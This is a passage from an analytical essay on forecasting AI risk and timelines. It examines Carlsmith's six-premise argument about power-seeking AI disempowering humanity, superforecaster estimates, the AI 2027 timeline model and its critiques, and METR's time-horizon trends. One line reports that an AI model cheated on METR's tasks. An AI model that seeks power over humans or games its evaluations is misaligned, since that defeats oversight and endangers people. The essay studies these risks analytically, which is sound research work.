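Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and tried restating the argument in three premises: APS systems become possible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones (35%), and misaligned systems go on to cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. This is a weak check, as he admits, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to make his numbers consistent. They are still slightly inconsistent. The three premises require less than the six, so their product should be at least as high, but it is 4.6% rather than 5.1%. Raising the 20% to 23% would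 fix this.

Someone who starts with beliefs similar to Carlsmith's can get a similar answer without copying his numbers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the premises for the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's, and got 3%. He then decided he had underestimated the probability of the fourth premise and moved to about 4%. He called the remaining difference between his answer and Carlsmith's tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

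In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving a reason. In an earlier published exchange, he had told Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, that he was thinking of revising the fifth premise, because worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may tend to be the same worlds in which it goes on to take over. That revision would correct for a shared cause and may partly explain the increase. It could hardly explain all of it, however, since the probability of the fifth premise would have to rise from 40% to about 78% to bring the total to 10% by itself.

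### What superforecasters made of the premises

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, asked superforecasters to review the argument and estimate the probability of each premise. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the work. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform. They made their last updates in May 2023.

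| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humans lose power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the numbers above | 5% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Superforecasters gave catastrophe a lower overall probability than Carlsmith did, mainly because they disagreed with him about what would happen after power-seeking AI caused a trillion dollars of damage. They were more confident than he was in the first three premises, and multiplying their first four medians gives a 10% chance of that much damage, close to his 14%. The fifth premise alone accounts for a factor of eight in the difference between the overall probabilities.

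The sixth premise is partly ethical because it concerns how bad it would be if humans permanently lost power to AI. Being good at predicting elections and missile tests doesn't make someone an authority on that. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95% for this premise, the product of their medians would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

Carlsmith moved only a little towards their answer. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, was unsure how far to trust their record on long-range questions, and had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. This is defensible, but it leaves open what evidence from other forecasters could have moved him further.

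The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for APS systems by the same date. Both estimates can be right because the definitions differ, but a small change in how the first milestone is defined can evidently change the estimate as much as a disagreement about AI can.

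### Why the medians don't multiply

The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians. It is tempting to read this as proof of the multiple-stage fallacy, but a gap like this can appear even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose that three people judge two stages and each multiplies correctly:

| Forecaster | First stage | Second stage | Product |
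|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The median of their products is 9%, while the product of their medians is 1%. If C had said 90% for both stages, the product of the medians would have been 81%, and the median of the products would still have been 9%. The product of the medians can therefore be lower or higher than the median of the products, depending on who gives which estimates.

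The earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report showed the opposite pattern. Twelve people, including philosophers and AI researchers, reviewed it before the superforecasters did, and nine of them gave a probability for each of the six premises. Multiplying the median probabilities for each premise gives 9.6%, but multiplying each reviewer's own probabilities and then taking the median of the nine results gives 3.5%.

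A proper test for the fallacy has to compare a person's direct estimate with the product of that same person's probabilities for the premises. In its survey, Good Judgment described the worry about long chains and asked forecasters whether their two numbers differed significantly, and in which direction. Group medians can't provide this comparison, because the person with the median view on one premise may not have the median view on the next.

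The nine earlier reviewers each gave six probabilities and an overall estimate. For eight of them, the overall estimate is within one percentage point of the product of their six probabilities. This doesn't show that they judged the chain well, because they could have calculated the overall estimate by multiplying. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who raised the multiple-stage worry in his review. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

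All twelve reviewers used the same six premises, but their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Thorstad's figure is so low mainly because he gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth. Sharing a list of premises clearly doesn't make people's estimates agree, but it does make it easy to see where they differ.

### Making survival the chain

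In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) repeats Yudkowsky's complaint about moderate probabilities, and he thinks the form of Carlsmith's argument produced much of its answer. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the roughly 1.6% that results from six stages at 50% each, as in Silver's forecast, and the 12.5% that results from three.

That description only loosely fits Carlsmith's numbers. The geometric mean of his six probabilities is 61%, and that of the three in his shorter version is 36%. He gave lower probabilities when he merged the stages, as a consistent forecaster should, so a fixed habit of saying "about half" can't explain his numbers. He may still have chosen the second set to match a total he already had in mind, which would support a subtler version of the criticism.

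Soares's answers to the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining 23% came from the chance that AI would arrive later than he expected. He then filled in the six-premise version off the cuff and got 69%. The longer version is slightly stricter, so some drop makes sense, but Soares suspected that he had set his later probabilities too low, even though he was actively looking for this effect.

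His main objection is about which outcome gets the chain. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, and humanity survives if any one of them doesn't happen. Carlsmith had also written the argument out in positive terms, as a list of ways to survive, and got 95%. Soares replied that this is the same calculation turned round, so it can't correct a bias in the original. He wanted to see a chain in which survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right. His illustration has three conditions:

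1. Humanity has at least 20 years to prepare: 50%.
2. The technical problem of alignment is fairly easy: 75%.
3. Researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently: 60%.

Together these give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that the numbers were not his own and only showed how moderate answers could make survival look unlikely.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and researchers who are not especially competent might still solve an easy problem. The full calculation from the earlier discussion of alternative routes shows how much rests on this. Let $x$ be the chance of surviving if at least one condition fails:

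$$P(\text{survival}) = 0.225 + 0.775x$$

If $x$ is 30%, the chance of survival is 46%. For it to reach the 95% that Carlsmith's original estimate implies, $x$ would have to be about 94%. A forecaster who accepts both sets of numbers must believe that humanity would almost always survive even without time, luck or competence. She may have good reasons, such as a sizeable chance that nobody builds APS systems by 2070. But if she had written only one of the chains, she wouldn't have seen how much she relied on those reasons.

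Carlsmith also argued that some claims really are chains. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, where the forecaster should multiply the probabilities. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides and making any shared cause a separate premise. Silver's forecast, for example, could have included the premise that Trump was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith considers three premises close to the minimum for AI risk, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. Soares agreed that some arguments are chains and others are lists of alternatives, but still thought Carlsmith had treated survival as a list when it should have been a chain.

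Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, had a related complaint. In a board game, he says, good players think about reaching a position from which they are likely to win. For AI, that would be a state in which aligned systems are in place and nobody can upset things by building a misaligned one. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to ask whether some particular system would take over, so they may forget how many developers have to behave safely. In an invented example, if 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. (Developers copy each other's methods and face the same rules, so the true figure would be higher.)

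Lifland gave the six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%, and put the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35 to 40%. The premises were Carlsmith's, so these numbers don't show what a chain of premises for success would have given. Carlsmith answered that a forecast of reaching a good future would have to cover much more than his report did, including people misusing aligned AI and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that a state in which nobody deploys a dangerous system is important. Lifland replied that even someone forecasting only obvious catastrophes has to ask which states would be stable enough to prevent them. He seems right about this, because a year without a takeover doesn't help if the next developer can cause one.

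Philosophers have argued about a similar structure in which humanity has several layers of protection, and disaster requires all of them to fail. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?*, a comment on one such model, that when a forecaster has no reason to favour any answer, the probability of disaster is higher than it first appears because of how the layers relate to each other. Four layers that each have an even chance of failing would give only a 6% chance of disaster if they were independent, but a forecaster's ignorance does not justify assuming that they are.

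### Ten stages to transformative AGI

A longer chain of premises led Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) to a much more extreme forecast of when AI will transform the economy. They entered their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Neither entrant was a sceptic about the technology. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting competitions.

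| Stage, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour for the work of one human | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
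| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The third stage lowers the total the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second. They think present hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and will improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. AGI would then have to run on no more than about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They are 80% sure that AGI's needs will be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. A bell curve with that spread on a logarithmic scale puts about 17% of the probability below one thousandth, close to their estimate of 16%.

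This number depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. If that estimate is ten times too high, the same calculation gives 26%, and if it is a thousand times too high, 50%. But even 50% at this stage would raise the total only from 0.4% to about 1.2%. To reach 10%, the bottom of the judges' range, the probabilities for the ten stages would need a geometric mean of 79%, compared with 58% for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates.

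They admit that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they reply to two of the standard objections, about alternative routes and conditioning. They say they chose stages general enough to cover many kinds of AGI, and they point out that several of their estimates would have been different without conditioning. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, but would also face a higher risk of war and regulation.

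The reply shows that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought about conditioning, though perhaps not enough about its order. By the end of the fifth stage, the world has the algorithms, the cheap computation, the robots and the chips. A war that destroyed the chip industry in 2035 would probably have prevented the fifth stage, so a forecaster who assumes that stage has succeeded should think such a war less likely. They say in a footnote that another order might make more sense in places, but that the order matters less for 2043 than for 2100. Any resulting error is small, because removing all five of the later stages would raise the total to only 1.1%.

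A shared cause could raise the total more. If AI becomes very good at research, it could speed up algorithms, chip design and robotics together. They doubt that AI will rapidly speed up hardware, because chips are close to physical limits. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to a world in which AI speeds everything up so much that each of the first five stages has a 90% chance. If she uses their numbers for the other 90% of worlds and keeps their five derailment risks in both cases, her total is 2.6%, more than six times theirs, and most of it comes from the world she considers unlikely.

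The definition also limits how much we can infer about danger from the 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that an AI used once to wipe out humanity wouldn't need to be cheap or good at ordinary work. Carlsmith's APS systems don't need robot bodies or a price below $25 an hour either. Using 0.4% as the probability of his first premise would therefore be a mistake, even after allowing for the different dates.

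They say the result was much lower than their intuition. Like the forecaster in the software example, they had two conflicting answers, and they concluded that the direct one was wrong. The conflict alone didn't justify that conclusion. They also needed a reason to trust ten conditional judgments, most of them about events without precedent, more than one overall judgment. Their essay gives detailed evidence on chips and energy, which supports some of the stages quite well. It gives less support for the probability that someone invents the algorithms, which they describe as "hard to say".

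Events up to late 2026 can test only some of the stages, and only partly, because every stage runs until 2043:

- The price of AI work and the growth of chip and electricity production can be tracked every year. Price is the most useful of these, since the cost stage has the lowest probability. But a low price for the tasks that AI can already do doesn't settle the price of a system that can do nearly all of them.
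- Progress in software bears on the first two stages. The growth of AI agents' working hours at Anthropic, described at the beginning, is a reason to raise one's estimate for the algorithms. It provides no evidence about robots, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" that would still fall short of their definition.
- The five risks of derailment barely change in so short a time. If they are spread evenly over the period and none has occurred by October 2026, the chance of avoiding all of them rises from 38% to about 45%, and the total from 0.4% to just under 0.5%.

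Anyone who thinks the forecast was badly wrong has to argue this from the technical stages. The absence of transformative AGI isn't yet evidence that the forecast was right, because almost everyone in 2023 expected that it wouldn't exist by now.

### Ranges for the premises, and which average to use

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay that Alex Bates posted online as Froolow, applied the method of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* to Carlsmith's premises. Bates gave each premise a distribution instead of a single number and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The headline estimate was 1.6%, but Bates put more weight on the shape of the result and argued that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, another grant-maker, and expected readers to find it radical because the organisers had treated 7% to 35% as the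 relevant range.

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, and the objection is that a funder deciding how much to spend needs a different average. To compute the geometric mean, one turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n probabilities, and turns the result back into a probability. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% in one kind of world and 0.1% in another, and we think the two are equally likely. The geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of about 3%. But in 1,000 such situations, half of each kind, we should expect about 250 catastrophes, so anyone deciding what to pay for protection, or how to bet, should use the ordinary average of 25%.

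Some commenters defended the geometric mean as a good way to combine forecasts from several equally well-informed people, though others, including Toby Ord, have disputed this. The essay's high-risk and low-risk worlds are ways the world might be, and averaging over those is a different task from combining people's opinions. If the distribution describes our uncertainty about which world we live in, the ordinary mean is the right one for the decision, even if most of it comes from a minority of dangerous worlds.

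The choice of average also makes a large difference with real answers. For the nine reviewers who gave all six probabilities, the ordinary average of their products is 11%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 1.3%. Much of that gap comes from Thorstad's answer, because one extremely low probability can pull a geometric mean down almost without limit. Without him, the ordinary average rises to 13% and the geometric figure to about 5%.

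The simulation can also lose track of which answers came from the same person. Among the nine reviewers, people who found one premise likely often found others likely too. If we keep each person's answers together, as Murray and colleagues did in their cyberattack models, the average risk is 11%. If we ignore this pattern and take the answer to each premise from a randomly chosen reviewer, the average falls to 5.6%.

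Bates recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, advice that doesn't depend on the disputed average. In the example with risks of 50% and 0.1%, learning which world we are in would change what we should do far more than refining the 25% average would. A distribution can show the gap between these possibilities, which a single product hides.

Bates treated the structure of the model as fixed, and so didn't test whether the six premises are the right ones. A commenter argued that allowing for other structures would probably raise the estimate, but it could also lower it. For instance, the estimated risk can fall by around a third if the model lets the solution to alignment and the catastrophe come in either order. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, responds to the lack of evidence by recommending that policymakers use tools for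 handling uncertainty that don't require experts to give a probability. That would avoid the argument over averages, but someone choosing between spending money on AI safety and on pandemics still has to decide, at least roughly, how likely each disaster is.

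## Models that estimate when AI will reach a given ability

The ten-stage chain about AGI gave the probability that everything would happen by a fixed date, 2043. With a timeline model, the forecaster instead estimates how far AI systems are from some ability and how fast they are improving, then calculates when they will reach it.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. In it she estimated when someone will be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, using rough reference points, or anchors, from biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, and the highest was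 the computation all animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She then used trends in the price of computing, in spending, and in the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when someone could afford this much computation.

Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative, and that training it might take less computation.

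Later reviews mostly fault Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, later estimated that for language models the halving took about eight months. Over five years, Cotra's rate reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of three to six, compared with about 180 at Epoch's rate. Her forecast of 2050 could still prove right, but Cotra, who now works at METR, expects an earlier date. In November 2026 she wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

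### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within three years. In *Timelines Forecast*, one of the supporting documents, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". The company could then use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

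Their first method extended a trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In March 2025 the horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes. The calculation had four steps:

1. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need.
2. Count how many doublings separate it from 15 minutes, and multiply by the time each doubling takes.
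3. Add about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one month because companies have better models internally than the ones they release.
4. Shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up the research along the way.

They ran these steps as a Monte Carlo simulation. Of the main inputs, only the 15 minutes was a direct measurement. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years on METR's tasks, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was six weeks. For the doubling time they chose 4.5 months, a compromise between the 7 months that METR had found since 2019, the 3.5 months since 2024, and an even faster trend on another test. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more.

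The second method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR has used to compare AI systems with people. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best human score, then added the time needed to close the gaps between those tidy tasks and real work at an AI company. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates. The table gives the median estimate for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

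| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

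The median of the simulated total is higher than these sums because most of the ranges have long upper tails. Lifland and Jurkovic also made the gaps positively correlated, since if one gap is hard to close, the others probably are too.

Some of the entries are themselves small decomposed forecasts. Lifland estimated the gap for vague goals by first guessing that removing one kind of feedback would set AI systems back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because the full gap is bigger, and then by 10 to 50%, because earlier steps would have closed part of it. He asked a language model for the product, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept it because it "seems roughly right". If the three ranges are independent and each is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their product is about 0.7 to 27 months. The difference hardly affects the forecast, but it shows that inputs to a computer simulation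 can be chosen quite informally.

With the first method, both forecasters got a median of 2027. With the second, Lifland got 2028, Jurkovic 2027 and FutureSearch 2032, so using different people's judgments in the same equations moved the median by up to five years. All of them then adjusted for what the model left out, which gave final medians of 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that it added a year mainly because governments might intervene, and because leading companies might stumble or have other priorities.

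The list of gaps can be incomplete, like the fault trees described earlier. *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The row for "anything else" is meant to cover gaps missing from the list. FutureSearch allowed almost three times as much time for that row as Lifland did. People who saw an incomplete fault tree usually underestimated the "other" category.

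### A growth curve that reaches infinity

A computational physicist went through the model's equations and code, and published the results under a pseudonym. As titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, points out, the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time has a strange consequence. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings that will ever happen take

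$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever it was at the start. After $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = 15 \text{ minutes} \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}$$

The next table compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth, before either one includes AI speeding up research.

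| Months after March 2025 | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (about 5 working years) |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year of new data the two curves would still be hard to tell apart, but two years later they would differ by a factor of about 150. The faster curve also makes other disagreements matter much less. Lifland's required horizon was about 80 times Jurkovic's. If the doubling time stays constant, AI would meet Lifland's requirement 28 months after Jurkovic's (at 73 months rather than 45), but if it shrinks, the gap would be only 8 months (37 rather than 29).

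A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This made the starting point 60 billion times lower, but the median date moved only to 2035. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the test shows something was wrong with the model, but says that the chance of accelerating growth was an estimate for AI as it was in 2025. Anyone who moves the starting point so far back, he argues, should lower that chance too. This is a fair reply to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify the choice of 10%, which neither forecaster had varied in the simulation even though it was one of the inputs that mattered most.

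METR's 11 data points were too few to determine the shape of the curve. titotal closely fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible if some points are trusted more than others. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The six curves show that most of the model's confidence about dates came from its authors' beliefs about the curve. They don't show that every date is plausible, because titotal endorsed none of them and didn't claim they were equally likely.

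Parts of the model also differed from its description. The text explained how Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores to find when AI would match the best human. The code never used that curve. Each forecaster had typed in a range of dates instead, and the ranges were quite different from the fitted one:

| Source of the date | 80% range |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | early 2026 to early 2027 |
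| Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |

titotal at first accused them of leaving these inputs out of the text, then found them in a table and apologised, but still thought that readers would assume the fitted curve was driving the result. A widely shared graph of the forecast had a similar problem. It didn't come from the model at all, and its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier when the model used 10%.

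In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a further error. The code was supposed to increase the speed-up from AI gradually as progress continued. In their example, where the speed-up grows from 1.1 times to 8.5 times, it should have been 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06 times. Correcting this error alone would have made the median date about nine months later.

### What Lifland defended and what he changed

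Lifland replied to titotal on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, agreed that the graph was misleading, and dropped an argument for accelerating growth that in fact counted against it. They defended the typed-in dates as a way to adjust the fitted curve for factors it didn't include. They also defended assuming a maximum score on RE-Bench, because a fit without that assumption implied that AI scores were already close to a limit of about 0.5, even though METR's reference solutions score 1.

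The larger disagreement was over whether to model factors for which there are no data. titotal wanted a simpler model, closer to METR's own straight extrapolation. Lifland answered that some of these factors are too important to leave out. He has a point, because a model with no term for AI speeding up research implicitly sets that effect to zero. But adding a term doesn't provide evidence about its size, and readers may mistake a complex model for a well-supported one. Built-in acceleration was a crux, since Lifland said that without it a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though the probability would still be above 10% on his other assumptions.

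Lifland had revised the model in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the second. The biggest cause was a change to the equations to better account for diminishing returns, so that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. This added 13 months to the first method's median and 8 to the second's. The revised version also replaced the fixed 10% with a range. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

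Mowshowitz sees the episode as the system working, since people who publish a wrong answer in detail get corrections that improve it. He also says that people have to make decisions about AI now and can't wait for a model that would satisfy a physicist. Both points are good reasons to publish, but they give no reason to trust the dates in the meantime. The coding error remained for eight months in one of the most closely read AI forecasts ever published. Most published models never get an audit like titotal's, and titotal had meant to ignore this one too, examining the code only after a video about *AI 2027* had drawn millions of views.

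### Changing one input at a time

The AI Futures Model, which replaced this one in December 2025, is the 33-parameter model that Kwa set out to simplify. It simulates how human labour, AI labour and computing power combine into research, and how research makes AI training more efficient. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much training an Automated Coder would need. The model's first results put full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mainly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then.

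About three months later, the forecasters moved their dates earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New AI models had continued the faster recent trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

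In a sensitivity analysis, the forecaster changes one input and holds the rest fixed to see how far the answer moves. The following much simplified version of Kokotajlo's change assumes that the current horizon is one hour and that every doubling takes equally long. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 69 months | 50 months |
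| One year | 60 months | 44 months |

The faster doubling time brings the date forward by 16 to 19 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by 6 to 9. The size of each effect depends on whether the other change has already been made, because a lower requirement saves fewer months when each doubling is quicker. Changing one input at a time generally has this limitation. The real model is more complicated, but Lifland's median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update reports no such cut in Lifland's required horizon. This also suggests that the doubling time and the new data account for most of the shift.

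The two changes were not independent evidence, because Claude Opus 4.6 was both one of the new data points behind the faster trend and the reason for the lower requirement. Using one model to shorten the forecast in two ways could be justified, since a single discovery can be relevant to two questions, but it makes the inputs' errors correlated in the way discussed earlier.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon, because nobody knew what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. One alternative was the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters preferred, was coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. If uplift is $u$ now, must reach $U$, and the excess over 1 doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

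$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right) \text{ months}$$

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These values put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in about May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 months |
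| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 months |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | 33 months |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 44 months |

With this method, the forecast depends much more on how useful AI is today than on how much uplift an Automated Coder needs, which hardly affects the result. People can in principle measure AI's current usefulness, but they still disagree about it. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because the people who expected most from AI were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026, the average answer was 4. An experiment that settled how useful AI is today would improve the forecast more than further thought about Automated Coders would.

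The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, because he says he guessed the inputs without working out what they implied. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and used the same equations for research and computing power. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for uplift.

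Explicit parameters don't account for all the disagreement between the forecasters. The AI Futures Project cited some parameter differences to explain why Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did. For the considerations outside the model, its best guess was that the two had "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far coding agents were from the goal.

### Uncertainty inside a single input

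METR's time horizon is the best-measured input in these models, but it is still very uncertain. METR reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. Ten more doublings would take 2.4 years at the first rate and 5.4 years at the second. This difference comes from choosing which years to use as a guide to the future, so more data on old AI models wouldn't remove it.

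The horizon of a single AI model can be just as uncertain. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest. Starting from one instead of the other changes the forecast date by more than a year at the faster growth rate and by about two and a half years at the slower one.

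The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take people years or decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted task length drops to hours or days.

The forecasts are harder to check against real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that AI manages much shorter tasks there than on METR's tests. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. His analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published anything comparable.

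The 2025 model allowed for some of the gap between tests and real work. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work, and raised this by a fixed factor of 20, to ten years, on METR's tasks because those are easier. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, a fixed factor isn't enough, and the models' dates are too early.

### A surprise in November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in earlier years (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that the use of AI made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up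 that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the set.

The model predicted the speed-up as a step towards its final answer, so the result is an early test of the model, which did badly. Direct judgments were also too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

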